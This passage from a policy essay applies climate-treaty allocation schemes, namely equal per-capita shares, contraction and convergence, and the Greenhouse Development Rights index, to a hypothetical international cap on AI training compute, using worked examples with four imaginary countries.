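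Finally, people who bear a danger may not want a licence to add to it. Someone in D who fears A's training runs gains no protection from 250 units for D's own developers. If nobody has a greater right than anyone else to endanger the world, that supports an equal say in the size of the cap more directly than it supports equal shares of compute. Caney (2012) argues in *Just Emissions* that votes must be equal because they express people's equal status as citizens, but that permits to emit do not have that meaning and need not be equal. By this reasoning, people should have an equal say over the cap, which resembles a vote, but need not have equal quotas of training compute, which resemble permits. Equal exposure to danger would be a further aim, and would require a budget of risk.

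### Unequal needs

Caney also disputes the premise that no difference between people justifies unequal shares. Some people need more fuel because they live in cold places, more electricity because they depend on medical equipment, or more transport because they are disabled, so equal permits would leave them worse off. Vanderheiden's version of the scheme partly meets this objection, since it covers everyone's subsistence emissions before dividing the rest equally.

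Equal shares per person suit compute poorly because the need for training compute barely depends on population. Heating twice as many homes takes roughly twice the fuel, but training a model takes the same compute whether 50 million people use it or 500 million. A 300-unit run would serve everyone in A as well as it would serve everyone in C, yet C receives ten times A's allowance. A small country that wants a model in its own language needs about as much training compute as a large one. Population would be a better guide to the need for inference, because running a model takes more compute as the number of users rises, but this cap doesn't cover inference.

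Caney's deeper objection is that equality matters for people's lives as a whole, not for each good separately. Someone with fewer emission permits could have more of something else. The commons argument has the same problem, because the atmosphere is only one of many things that humanity arguably holds in common, along with deep-seabed minerals, fish in the open ocean, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Someone who believes in sharing the commons equally should want equal shares of the commons' total value, which doesn't require equal shares of any one resource.

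Defenders of a separate rule for emissions reply that diplomats would never finish if they had to settle global justice as a whole. Caney answers that combining issues often makes agreement easier. The treaties on CFCs succeeded partly because they linked limits on the chemicals to money, substitute technology and the threat of trade restrictions. An AI treaty could link issues in a similar way. D might well prefer cash, or guaranteed access to A's models, over 250 units it cannot use, and if so there is little reason to insist on giving it the units.

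### States as holders of the shares

The argument is that each person has an equal claim, but a treaty would give the allowances to governments. Caney compares these governments to trustees, who may neglect the people they are supposed to serve. He mentions a proposal by the philosopher Henry Shue to make some emission rights non-transferable, so that a government cannot sell the rights its people need to live.

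Governments can easily pass emission rights on to households as rations or payments. Rationing does not work for training compute, because each person's share, a millionth of a unit in the example, is too small to train anything useful. The government has to give the allowance to a few developers or use it directly, and it could build systems to surveil the citizens on whose behalf it received the compute. A treaty could attach conditions, such as public access to the resulting models, but an authoritarian government would have strong reasons to refuse them.

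Caney treats unreliable trustees as a problem for policy design, not for the theory of who is entitled to what. That seems right, because citizens keep their claims even under a bad government. But when the shares are useless to individuals and valuable to governments, "equal shares per person" describes how the allowances are calculated much better than who benefits from them.

### Counting the population

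If the allowances follow current population, countries that grow faster than the rest gain units that the others lose. If D's population doubles to 500 million while the others stay the same, its allowance rises from 250 units to 400, C's falls from 500 to 400 and A's falls from 50 to 40. Critics of equal shares in climate policy object that this rewards population growth, which tends to raise emissions.

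The usual remedy is to base shares on each country's population in a fixed base year. D would then keep its 250 units, but it would have half a unit per million people while every other country had one. In effect, people born after the base year would add nothing to their country's share. Mathie acknowledges that no base year is obviously correct.

A study for the Dutch government, which Agarwal and Narain describe, took a middle course. It divided a carbon budget of 300 billion tonnes up to 2100 among groups of countries by person-years, the sum of each group's existing and projected population in every year. Industrialised countries received 48 billion tonnes, which they would have used up by 1999 at their 1986 rate of emissions. This method counts future people without rewarding population growth beyond the forecast, although governments would argue about the forecast.

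The choice of population base year matters much less for compute than for carbon, because a compute cap is likely to need revision within a few years. A population growing by 2.5 percent a year increases by only 8 percent in three years, and better algorithms would change what a unit of compute achieves by far more in that time. It also seems unlikely that a government would encourage births to obtain a larger training quota. The base year would become a serious problem only if the cap lasted for decades, since a population growing at that rate takes 28 years to double.

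Negotiators would also have to decide whether children count. Liu shows that in the 2010s the share of people under 15 ranged across regions from about 15 percent to 45 percent, and argues that comparisons of emissions per head leave out these differences in the size of the workforce. In the four-country example, suppose half of D's people are of working age, compared with three-fifths in each of the other countries. If the formula counted only people of working age, D's allowance would fall from 250 units to 217. Leaving out children might be reasonable if compute shares are meant to support national economies, but it is hard to defend if they are meant to recognise everyone's stake in a dangerous technology, because children will live with the results for longest.

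### Rich countries that would gain

Many people favour equal shares because they expect the poor to benefit. Posner and Sunstein (2009) argue in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?* that equal shares are a poor way to help them. A rich country and a poor one with the same population receive the same number of permits, and nothing ensures that a poor country's government passes on the benefit to its poor citizens. They compare equal shares with openly redistributive allocations and with allocations based on existing emissions, and conclude that equal shares do badly at balancing welfare, fairness and what governments will accept. They also conclude that insisting on equal shares could make a climate treaty impossible.

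In climate policy, a reasonable reply is that a poorly targeted transfer may be better than none. Rich countries generally emit more per person than poor ones, so selling permits would still move money roughly from rich to poor, and rich governments have shown little willingness to give the same sums as aid.

That reply is weaker for compute, because many rich countries have little of it. The European Union has a slightly smaller share of advanced AI clusters than of the world's population, so it would gain a little if countries redivided the existing stock by population. Italy and Australia would gain a lot relative to what they have now. Some of the compute the United States gave up would go to countries nearly as rich.

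The feasibility objection is also harder to answer. Posner and Sunstein worried about a treaty that the big emitters would not sign. In the example, A holds 70 percent of the compute, so a cap without A would leave most of the world's training unrestricted. Equal shares would require A to cut its use by 96 percent, compared with only 50 percent if everyone halved their use.

### A small country with a large AI industry

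A's loss would be less severe than an overnight cut of 96 percent in carbon dioxide emissions, which would deprive a country of most of its power and transport. A could still run its existing models on chips that it no longer used for training, so its hospitals and offices would face little disruption at first. But A would lose the ability to develop better models, and with it a technical and military lead that its government might value more than the income.

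A's companies could also get around the cut by renting computing power in C, where the allowance exceeds current use by 340 units. If the treaty counted training where the chips are, A's companies could fill C's allowance, and C would earn rent and taxes but not control the models. If the treaty counted training by the developer's nationality, a company could set up a subsidiary in C. Either way, training compute would appear much more equally distributed than before, but many of the same people would still make the decisions.

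### A populous country without an AI industry

An allowance would permit D to use compute but would not supply it. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) gives figures that show how little many countries could do with an allowance. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people, so it would be entitled to 180 of every 1,000 units, but it has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. It has around 150 data centres, against more than 2,500 in the United States, and analysts estimate that it needs at least 700 more to meet ordinary demand.

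Electricity is an even more basic constraint. In 2022, about 600 million Africans, or about 43 percent of the population, had no electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, enough for a frontier training run, draws roughly 150 megawatts with its cooling. Effoduh and colleagues mention as a promising sign that South Africa's largest data-centre operator is building a 120-megawatt solar farm, but even at midday it could not power such a cluster. Engineers are scarce too. By one estimate they cite, the United States has 50 to 60 percent of the world's top AI researchers, while Africa produces less than 5 percent of AI research.

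Suppose that countries cannot sell unused shares, and that in the first year C and D can train no more than they do now because they lack the chips and staff. C uses 160 of its 500 units and D uses 40 of its 250, while A and B use their full allowances of 50 and 200. The world then trains with 450 units instead of 1,000, so a scheme that governments adopted to divide a 50 percent cut produces a cut of more than 77 percent. People who want the cap for safety might welcome this, but C and D would gain only a smaller gap between themselves and A.

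D could rent computing power abroad. Effoduh and colleagues report that renting from a European data centre can be slow for a user in West Africa because of limited undersea cables, and several times more expensive relative to local incomes. Renting would also leave D dependent on countries that could cut off access in a dispute. Cheaper training may help more. DeepSeek put the cost of training a leading model in late 2024 at about $6 million, although that covered only the chip time for the final run, not the research before it.

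Effoduh and colleagues judge whether AI arrangements are fair by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries are building their own capacity. An equal allowance would give D a claim to some of the benefits and perhaps a stronger bargaining position. But it would not provide the power stations, chips or trained staff that D needs to use 250 units, and paying for those would probably be the most expensive part of the treaty.

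## Contraction and convergence: from current use to equal shares

Contraction and convergence is a compromise between dividing a total by population and dividing it by current use. Large users find it easier to accept than immediate equality, but they receive much more than an equal share until the convergence date.

### Origins of the scheme

Aubrey Meyer, a professional musician, devised contraction and convergence after co-founding the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group, in London in 1990. The group's dossier *Contraction & Convergence* defines the scheme in two steps. Governments first agree on a safe maximum concentration of greenhouse gases and a path of falling world emissions that stays within it (the contraction). They then divide each year's total so that countries' shares move in a straight line towards equality per person by a negotiated date (the convergence). The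 group suggested a date between 2020 and 2050, along with a fixed population base year. Countries could trade their allowances, and governments would revise the path and the date as the science developed.

India introduced the model at the UN climate talks in 1995, and the Africa Group formally proposed it in 1997. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution made the model its first recommendation in 2000, and the German government's advisory council on global change adopted it in 2003. Adair Turner, who chaired the UK's climate committee, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he could not imagine a feasible and fair deal that did not end in roughly equal emission rights per person by mid-century.

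The Global Commons Institute also claims that governments agreed to the scheme "in principle" at Kyoto in 1997. This seems too strong, because the American statement it quotes from the conference says only that the scheme contains elements for a possible later agreement. Neither the Kyoto Protocol nor the Paris Agreement has a convergence date.

### The formula and a worked decade

If convergence takes T years, a country's share in year t is:

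share = (1 − t/T) × current share + (t/T) × population share

Its allowance is that share multiplied by the cap for the year. Suppose the four countries converge over ten years while the cap falls by 100 units a year, from 2,000 to 1,000. In year five, A's share is 37.5 percent, halfway between 70 percent and 5 percent, so A receives 562.5 of the 1,500 units.

| Year | Cap | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
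| 0 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 400 | 160 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,026 | 360 | 295 | 119 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 562.5 | 300 | 435 | 202.5 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 216 | 240 | 499 | 245 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 250 |

C's allocation is large enough for a frontier run of 300 units from shortly after year two. B's becomes too small for one after year five, and A's shortly after year seven. D's is never large enough.

If the cap and the shares change smoothly, the world uses 15,000 units over the decade. A receives 6,167 of them, or 41 percent, with 5 percent of the people. C has ten times A's population and receives 4,000. The result depends heavily on the convergence date, as these shares of the decade's compute show:

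| Year of convergence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 5% | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 37% | 18% |
| 10 | 41% | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| 20 | 56% | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Never | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |

B has no stake in the date, because it already uses the world average per person.

For carbon, late convergence means that shares become equal when little of the budget is left. Gignac and Matthews (2015), in *Allocating a 2 °C cumulative carbon budget to countries*, applied the linear formula to a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes from 2014 onwards. The world would use two-thirds of this budget before convergence in 2035, or close to 90 percent before convergence in 2050. An annual compute budget, however, renews every year, so countries would continue to receive equal shares after convergence for as long as the treaty lasted.

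To make up for the delay, Gignac and Matthews suggest recording a carbon debt for each country that emits more than its equal share and a credit for each that emits less. In the worked example, the same accounting gives A a debt of 5,417 units over the decade, of which it owes 3,500 to C and 1,917 to D. A could not realistically repay this in compute. Its allowance after year ten is 50 units a year, so repayment would take more than a century even if A trained nothing. A would have to compensate C and D with money or access to its models.

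### Transition costs and past use

The usual defence of a gradual start is practical. The Australian economist Ross Garnaut, who put the scheme at the centre of a climate review for his government, wrote that "adjustment to equal per capita emissions entitlements will take time". People in high-emitting countries depend on fossil fuels for their homes, commutes and jobs, and closing a power station decades early wastes most of what it cost to build.

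Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, turns this into a moral argument that, unlike Bovens's defence of grandfathering, does not rely on property rights. Knight imagines two equally rich countries, High and Low, which emit 10 and 5 tonnes and must cut their combined emissions to 10. Equal shares would make High cut 5 tonnes and Low none. A split of 6 and 4 would spare High the most painful part of its cut while burdening Low only modestly, and would probably leave people better off overall. High's past emissions are therefore a reason to give it a larger share, although other reasons may outweigh it.

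The argument from transition costs justifies much less extra compute for heavy users than contraction and convergence gives them. Knight accepts that, on utilitarian grounds, rich countries should not get more than the average, because the same resources do more good for poor people. In year five of the example, A still has 11 units per million people, while the world average is 1.5 and D has less than one. If A is rich and D is poor, transition costs alone cannot justify that gap. They might justify giving the United States somewhat more compute than Italy, which is also rich but has far less compute to give up.

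Critics object that a gradual start rewards countries for having used too much. Caney, quoted by Knight, says that grandfathering "seems perverse". *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward grows when researchers update their calculations. Each update starts from a country's latest emissions, so a country that has failed to cut emissions gets an easier path.

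In the example, suppose that A ignores the schedule and still has 70 percent of the world's training compute in year five. If negotiators draw a new line from there to equality in year ten, A's allowance for year six is 798 units instead of the original 434. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the starting shares once, but governments that expected such a treaty would have a reason to build up their compute before the starting date, since each extra percentage point in a country's starting share would add 83 units to its allowance over the decade.

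Robiou du Pont and colleagues instead calculate allocations that start immediately at an equitable level. They base these on national wealth and past emissions rather than equal shares per person, and find that the allocations of the United States, Canada and Australia fall below zero before 2035. No country could cut its own emissions that fast. But an allocation determines only who pays for cuts, so these countries could meet part of their obligation by paying for cuts abroad. Every G20 country in the comparison except India would owe more under an immediate start than under a 20-year transition.

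The same reasoning applies to compute if countries can trade. With equal shares from the first day and a cap still at 2,000 units, A would own 100 units and want to use 1,400. C and D together would own 1,300 more than they use. A could buy those 1,300, and no developer would have to change its plans. Training can therefore change gradually even if ownership of the allowances changes at once, and the transition period mainly spares A from paying C and D.

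### Chips and power stations

The argument from wasted capital is much weaker for AI. A coal-fired power station can run for forty years, whereas companies usually write off AI servers within about six. A country that stopped replacing its training chips could shrink its stock quickly without scrapping any that still had much value. It could also cut training immediately by switching the chips to inference. Data-centre buildings and power connections last longer, but they work just as well for inference.

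Research teams would still lose their work in the transition, and investors who had paid for chips in the hope of better models would lose money. Whether they deserve protection depends partly on what they knew. Knight is inclined to excuse people who came to depend on high emissions before the 1990s, when few understood climate change. AI companies have less of an excuse, because the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and most of the world's AI computing power has been built since then.

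A better reason for delay is that poorer countries need time to build. Immediate equality would give D hundreds of units it could not use, while the ten-year schedule gives it 82 in year one, about twice its current use. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre that took around four months to build and a planned gigawatt-scale site that should take 12 months. These are the fastest cases, and a country that also has to expand its electricity grid would need several years. That supports a short transition, but hardly one of ten or twenty years.

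The schedule could also hold back newcomers that do manage to build. If D's demand grew fivefold in a year, as the compute used in the largest training runs has, D would need 200 units in year one but be allowed only 82. Poor countries face a slower version of this problem with emissions. Höhne and Moltmann (2009), in *Sharing the effort under a global carbon budget*, calculated that convergence by 2050 would require even the least developed countries to cut emissions after 2025.

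Höhne and Moltmann also describe a variant, common but differentiated convergence, in which rich countries start converging at once. A developing country joins them only when its emissions per person reach a set fraction of the falling world average. Until then it has no binding limit, but also no surplus allowances to sell. In some of their scenarios the threshold is 35 percent below the average. If the same threshold applied to compute, D could use up to 309 units in year one. To keep the world total at 1,900, A and B would have to give up whatever extra compute C and D used.

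### The value of equality after ten years

Delaying equal shares matters more if an early lead in AI is hard to reverse. In the ten-year example, A can make frontier runs for seven years, with several a year at first. If A used the resulting models to gain a lasting military advantage or to automate its research, C's 500 units in year ten might be worth little. Emissions offer no such advantage, since a tonne of coal burned in D in 2050 produces the same heat however much coal A burned earlier.

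Nobody knows whether an early lead would be decisive. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, a short lead compared with a ten-year treaty, and followers have so far been able to catch up with earlier models. Better algorithms also make later allowances more valuable. If efficiency tripled each year in every country and the cap followed the same path, A would have 41 percent of the decade's operations but only about 11 percent of its effective compute, because most of the effective compute would come in the last two years. But if governments tightened the cap to cancel out the better algorithms, A's share of effective compute would return to 41 percent.

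C and D also have to trust that the treaty will last. Finke recommends an initial term of five years for an agreement to limit AI, with withdrawal possible at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. If a ten-year convergence schedule ended after five years, A would have received 55 percent of the compute used under the treaty, and the parties would never have reached equal shares. Convergence within the first term would be safer for C and D. The parties could also treat the shares separately from the cap, so that the promise of equal shares stayed in force whenever they renewed the cap.

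### A cap that rises

Climate negotiators expect permitted emissions to fall, but an AI cap might rise if researchers learned to build more powerful systems safely. Finke examines what should trigger such an increase. Eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, offer little guidance because none specifies what achievement would end the agreement.

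Finke thinks a good condition should above all reflect the actual risk, but also be easy to verify and leave governments some freedom. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to safety. A period without AI accidents is only weak evidence of safety, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident deliberately. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would reflect the risk best, but experts disagree on how to measure it. Finke therefore proposes that a new organisation spend the first five years working out conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it.

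Finke discusses a per-run ceiling, but similar conditions could govern an aggregate budget. The convergence formula would still work, because it sets shares separately from the total. If the four countries immediately cut the cap to 1,000 units and then raised it steadily to 2,000 over ten years, the decade's total would again be 15,000 units. A would receive 34 percent of it rather than 41, because more of the compute would be allocated after shares had become more equal.

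How much each country gained from an increase would depend on its timing. A would get 57 of an extra 100 units in year two but only 18 in year eight, while C's portion would rise from 16 to 42. A would therefore have a reason to declare AI safe early, and C would have a reason to wait, regardless of the evidence. Dividing every increase by population from the start would largely remove A's motive, because A would get only 5 of each extra 100 units.

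If the cap rises, countries could reach equal shares without taking more from A after the initial cut. If A kept 700 units, or 14 per million people, the cap would have to rise from 1,000 to 14,000 before every other country had as much per person. A carbon budget could not grow that much. Whether an AI budget could would depend on advances in safety, and because a treaty cannot schedule those, C and D would have to accept a promise of equality with no date.

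## The Greenhouse Development Rights index: responsibility and capacity

Greenhouse Development Rights (GDRs) grew out of contraction and convergence, but they divide the effort of cutting emissions rather than the right to emit. Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha (2007) published the scheme in *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World*, and Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues revised it a year later in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*. They had come to think that equal shares per person were no longer enough, because rich countries had already used so much of the carbon budget that an equal share of the rest would be too small for poor countries to develop on.

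Under the Greenhouse Development Rights (GDRs) framework, poor people have no obligation to contribute to the global climate effort, whichever country they live in. The Responsibility and Capacity Indicator (RCI) gives each country's share of that effort as a percentage.

### From personal incomes to a national index

The calculation starts with a development threshold, a yearly income below which a person has neither capacity nor responsibility. Baer and colleagues consider the usual poverty lines of one or two dollars a day far too low. They rely on the economist Lant Pritchett, who puts a meaningful global poverty line at about $16 a day, or $6,000 a year, after adjusting for local prices. Around that income, malnutrition, high infant mortality and poor schooling become the exception. The 2007 edition set the threshold 50 percent above that line, at $9,000. The 2008 edition lowered it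 to $7,500 because further research on China and India suggested that people there begin to have a little money to spare at about that income.

Capacity is the income that a country's residents have above the threshold:

capacity = sum of (income − threshold) over everyone who earns more than the threshold

With a threshold of $9,000, someone who earns $15,000 adds $6,000 to their country's capacity, and someone who earns $8,000 adds nothing. Baer and colleagues use a country's average income and its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to estimate how many people earn each amount.

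Because the index sums capacity over individuals, two countries with the same average income can have very different capacities. The 2007 edition illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Fairland and Unfairland, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. Everyone in Fairland earns $5,000, which is below the threshold, so its capacity is zero. In Unfairland, 98 percent of people earn $3,000 and the other 2 percent earn $103,000. Those 20,000 people each earn $94,000 above the threshold, so Unfairland's capacity is $1.88 billion. If the formula used national averages, neither country would owe anything, despite Unfairland's rich minority.

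Responsibility is a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, minus the part that comes from consumption below the threshold. Since few countries record emissions by household, Baer and colleagues assume that emissions within a country rise in proportion to income. If a person earning the threshold income of $9,000 has emitted 9 tonnes since 1990, someone in the same country earning $15,000 has emitted 15 tonnes, and 6 of those count toward the country's responsibility.

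The two editions combine responsibility (R) and capacity (C) differently:

2007: RCI = R^0.4 × C^0.6

2008: RCI = 0.5 × R + 0.5 × C

In the 2007 version, the result for each country still has to be divided by the world total to give a percentage. In the 2008 version, R and C can be percentages from the start. Baer and colleagues switched to the sum because it is simpler and behaves more sensibly for unusual countries. For most others, the change made little difference. These are the 2007 results, as percentages of the world total:

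| | Population | Income | Emissions 1990–2005 | Capacity | Responsibility | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7 | 20.2 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 37.0 | 34.3 |
| European Union | 7.7 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 26.6 |
| China | 20.4 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Russia | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| India | 17.0 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The threshold largely determines how the index divides the effort among countries. China had almost 15 percent of the world's income but only 7 percent of its capacity, because about four-fifths of Chinese people earned less than the $9,000 threshold. India, with a sixth of the world's people, owed one three-hundredth of the effort.

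The 2008 edition recalculates the index for each year from forecasts of income and emissions. A country's obligation therefore grows as its people become richer, and negotiators don't have to decide when it stops being "developing". China's index rises from 5.5 percent in 2010 to 15.3 percent in 2030, while that of the United States falls from 33.1 to 25.5 percent.

### From the index to an allowance

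To turn the index into national limits, Baer and colleagues subtract each country's part of the total cut from its baseline:

allowance = baseline − RCI × (total baseline − cap)

The Greenhouse Development Rights baselines exclude some of the emissions that countries could avoid at no cost. Rich countries must make all of their no-cost cuts themselves before the remaining cuts are shared among countries, while developing countries must make only half of theirs because they face more practical obstacles.

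In the 2008 edition, the United States has a baseline of about 1,640 million tonnes of carbon in 2020. Its share of the global cut is about 1,080 million tonnes, which leaves an allowance of 560 million. By 2030 that share exceeds its entire baseline, so its allowance is negative. Even if the United States ended all its emissions, it would still have to pay for cuts in other countries. Baer and colleagues intend this result, because the payments would let poorer countries develop without fossil fuels.

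### The four countries under the index

In the four-country example, suppose capacity above the threshold is $3,000 billion in A, $2,000 billion in B, $900 billion in C and $100 billion in D. That is $60,000 per person in A and $400 in D. Responsibility is each country's share of past training compute. The countries must together cut 1,000 of the 2,000 units they use, and current use is the baseline.

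| Country | Capacity share | Responsibility share | RCI | Cut | Allowance | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 65% | 650 | 750 | 75% |
| B | 33.3% | 16% | 24.7% | 247 | 153 | 15% |
| C | 15% | 3% | 9% | 90 | 70 | 7% |
| D | 1.7% | 1% | 1.3% | 13 | 27 | 3% |

A is by far the richest country per person and has done four-fifths of the world's past training. The index assigns it almost two-thirds of the cut, yet its share of compute rises from 70 to 75 percent. A cuts its use by 46 percent, while B cuts its use by 62 percent and C, which is much poorer, by 56 percent. A can still make two frontier runs a year, and no other country can make one. Under equal per-capita shares, A would have 50 units instead of 750.

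### When a country gains share

The result does not depend on a quirk of the numbers. Let s be a country's share of the total baseline, r its RCI, T the total baseline and K the cap. Its allowance is sT − r(T − K). Dividing by K gives its share of the cap:

share of cap = s + (s − r) × (T − K)/K

The last factor is positive whenever the cap is below the baseline. A country therefore gains share if its RCI is smaller than its share of the baseline, and loses share if it is larger. In the example, the last factor is 1, so A gains 70 − 65 = 5 percentage points.

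A stricter cap makes the gain larger. If the countries agreed on a cap of 500 units, the factor would be 3 and A would hold 85 percent of the cap. B's allowance would become negative with cuts of more than about 81 percent, and C's with cuts of more than 89 percent, but A's would never become negative.

For carbon dioxide, the same rule reduces the largest rich emitter's share. The United States produced 23.7 percent of emissions from 1990 to 2005 and had an RCI of 34.3 percent. If its share of the baseline is close to the first figure, halving world emissions would reduce the American share to about 13 percent, while India's would rise from 3.8 percent to 7.3. Because poor people also burn fuel, emissions are more evenly spread than income above $9,000. The effect reverses for training compute, which is less evenly spread than that income.

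Rough real-world figures suggest that the United States would gain from a GDRs quota for compute. The 2008 edition projected that the United States would have 29.7 percent of world capacity in 2010, and the share is probably lower now. Even if the United States bore all the responsibility for past training, its RCI would be the average of 29.7 and 100, or about 65 percent, which is still below its 72 percent share of AI compute. If chip shares are a fair guide to training, a worldwide cut of one half would raise the American share to about 79 percent at that RCI.

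### Baselines that grow

A defender of GDRs could object that current use is the wrong baseline for C and D. The scheme is meant to leave room for growth, and the 2008 edition's forecasts for developing countries include a great deal of it. Faster growth in C and D soon removes A's advantage. If their combined baseline rises from 200 units to 277 while A's and B's do not change, A's share of the cap falls back to 70 percent, and further growth reduces it below that.

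Much depends, however, on which countries grow. The cap in this table is always 1,000 units:

| Baseline | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current use | 750 | 153 | 70 | 27 |
| C and D triple, A and B unchanged | 490 | 55 | 354 | 101 |
| All four double | 850 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| All four grow fivefold | 1,150 | −220 | −10 | 80 |

Tripling the baselines of C and D gives C enough compute for a frontier run, mostly at the expense of A, while B loses almost two-thirds of its allowance. But if all four baselines grow at the same rate, A ends up with more than before. Fivefold growth, the recent yearly rate for frontier language models, would entitle A to more than the entire cap. B and C would owe cuts larger than their baselines, so they would have to pay for the remaining cuts elsewhere.

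Growth could favour C and D, but such a forecast would be hard to defend because both countries lack chips, engineers and electricity, whereas A's companies have the money and skill to expand at once. Growth would also raise C's and D's RCIs, as it does for China in the 2008 edition. Suppose C and D triple their baselines while C's RCI rises from 9 to 15 percent and A's falls from 65 to 59. C's allowance is then 270 units, too few for a frontier run, instead of 354.

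Countries with a low RCI have the strongest incentive to forecast high. If C adds 100 units to its forecast, the total cut grows by 100, but C bears only 9 of that. C's allowance therefore rises by 91 units, while A's falls by 65. If A adds 100 units to its own forecast, its allowance rises by only 35.

Baer and colleagues expect governments to manipulate their baselines, but think any scheme for sharing effort has this problem, because negotiators always compare a proposed target with what their country would have done anyway. Publishing the baselines would at least expose them to scrutiny.

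That reply is fair for energy, where the International Energy Agency publishes detailed projections. Even so, the 2008 edition had to replace the previous year's emissions scenarios because actual emissions had already exceeded them. Forecasts of national training compute would rest on a few years of data and the plans of perhaps a dozen companies. A twofold error in the baseline forecast would change the allowances more than most arguments about fairness would.

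### Sharing costs instead of quotas

The 2008 edition describes a second use for the index that needs no national baselines. Countries could pay into an international fund in proportion to their RCIs. If the fund needed $1 trillion in 2020, the United States would pay about $290 billion, China $100 billion and India $12 billion. Baer and colleagues also calculate what individuals might pay if the total cost were 1 percent of world income. An American on $30,000 would pay $395 a year and a Swede on the same income $177, because Americans have emitted more. Someone on $5,000 would pay nothing in either country.

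The index suits this purpose much better than it suits quotas for compute. Suppose the four countries need $60 billion a year for inspections, safety research and wider access to AI. A would pay $39 billion, B $14.8 billion, C $5.4 billion and D $0.8 billion. A's bill is 1.3 percent of its income above the threshold, and each of the others pays less than 1 percent. No country can reduce its bill by inflating a forecast.

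In climate policy, quotas and payments have much the same result because of where emissions must be cut. *The Greenhouse Development Rights framework* (Kartha, Baer and colleagues, 2009) starts from the observation that developing countries must make the vast majority of the cuts. Rich countries are obliged to pay for cuts that can be made in poor countries, so money flows from rich to poor.

With compute, the opportunities to cut are in the rich country. Suppose the cheapest way to meet the cap is for all four countries to halve their use. A then cuts 700 units, although its obligation is only 650. B and C have obligations of 247 and 90 but cut only 200 and 80. They would have to pay for the difference, and most of their money would go to A.

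Rich countries without an AI industry would be in an even stranger position. By the 2007 edition's figures, Italy had about 3.8 percent of world capacity. If it did no training and bore no responsibility, the 2008 formula would give it an RCI of 1.9 percent. It would then owe 19 of every 1,000 units that the world had to cut, despite having no training to cut. This makes sense as a financial obligation, since Italians can afford to help pay for inspections, but it's absurd as a quota because Italy would have a negative allowance for something it had never used. The 2007 formula would avoid this by multiplying responsibility and capacity, which would give Italy an RCI of zero, but then Italy would not contribute to the inspections either.

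A treaty could therefore use the index to share the costs and another rule to share the compute. Negotiators would still have to agree on which costs count. A government that cuts emissions pays for things like wind turbines or insulation, whereas A's main loss under a compute cap would be the profit and influence it would have gained from better models. If the fund compensated A for $600 billion of lost profit, C would owe $54 billion, even though A's own training created most of the danger. Limiting the fund to inspections, safety research and access would avoid such transfers.

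### Responsibility for past training

Baer and colleagues give two reasons to hold countries responsible for past emissions. Each tonne used up some of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, leaving less for others, and it also does harm.

The first reason does not hold for a compute budget that renews every year. Responsibility would make more sense if the budget covered all training over several years, but only for runs since the budget began.

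The second reason is stronger, because models, methods and research teams outlast the runs that produced them. A company that trained a powerful model in 2025 still has it, and may have drawn competitors into a race. But a country's total past FLOP measures its contribution to today's risk only crudely, because these effects don't add up like tonnes of carbon dioxide. A newer model often makes an older one irrelevant, and one published method may increase the danger more than a thousand routine training runs. Some past training has also reduced the danger, because safety researchers needed capable models to study.

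Responsibility could also be based on benefit. It seems fair for countries to pay something for a lead that the cap preserves, even if they did nothing wrong. The payment would then depend on the value of that lead, which again is not proportional to the computing operations they used.

Ignorance of the risks is a weaker excuse for AI development than for carbon emissions. Baer and colleagues count emissions only from 1990, when the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made the risks widely known. They concede that some people knew about the risks earlier. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius identified the possibility of warming in 1896, and advisers to President Johnson studied it in the 1960s. But by 1990, industrialised countries had been burning coal on a large scale for well over a century.

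Most AI compute, by contrast, is newer than the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. If the capacity that manufacturers add has doubled every nine months throughout, about 97 percent of all AI compute built by the end of 2026 will have been built after the letter. Two months after the letter, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

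A government could reply that these warnings lacked the authority of the climate panel, whose reports governments approve, and that many AI researchers rejected them. This is a reasonable defence against blame, particularly for countries whose officials took advice from the sceptics. It is less convincing for companies whose chief executives signed the warnings.

If the world's training compute grows fivefold a year, the latest year accounts for four-fifths of all the training compute ever used. The starting date chosen for measuring responsibility therefore has little effect, and a country's responsibility is close to its share of current use. For carbon dioxide, a single year is a small part of the total since 1990.

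If a country's responsibility equals its share of current compute use, its RCI lies halfway between that share and its share of capacity. Any country with a larger share of compute use than of capacity then has an RCI below its share of the baseline, and gains from the quota formula. Counting past training therefore does little to correct the largest user's advantage.

Assigning responsibility to countries is also difficult. Baer and colleagues planned to adjust their figures for traded goods, since a factory in China may emit carbon dioxide while making products for Europeans. Treaty negotiators would again have to choose whether to assign past training by the location of the chips or the nationality of the developer, and they could also consider which country's people use the models.

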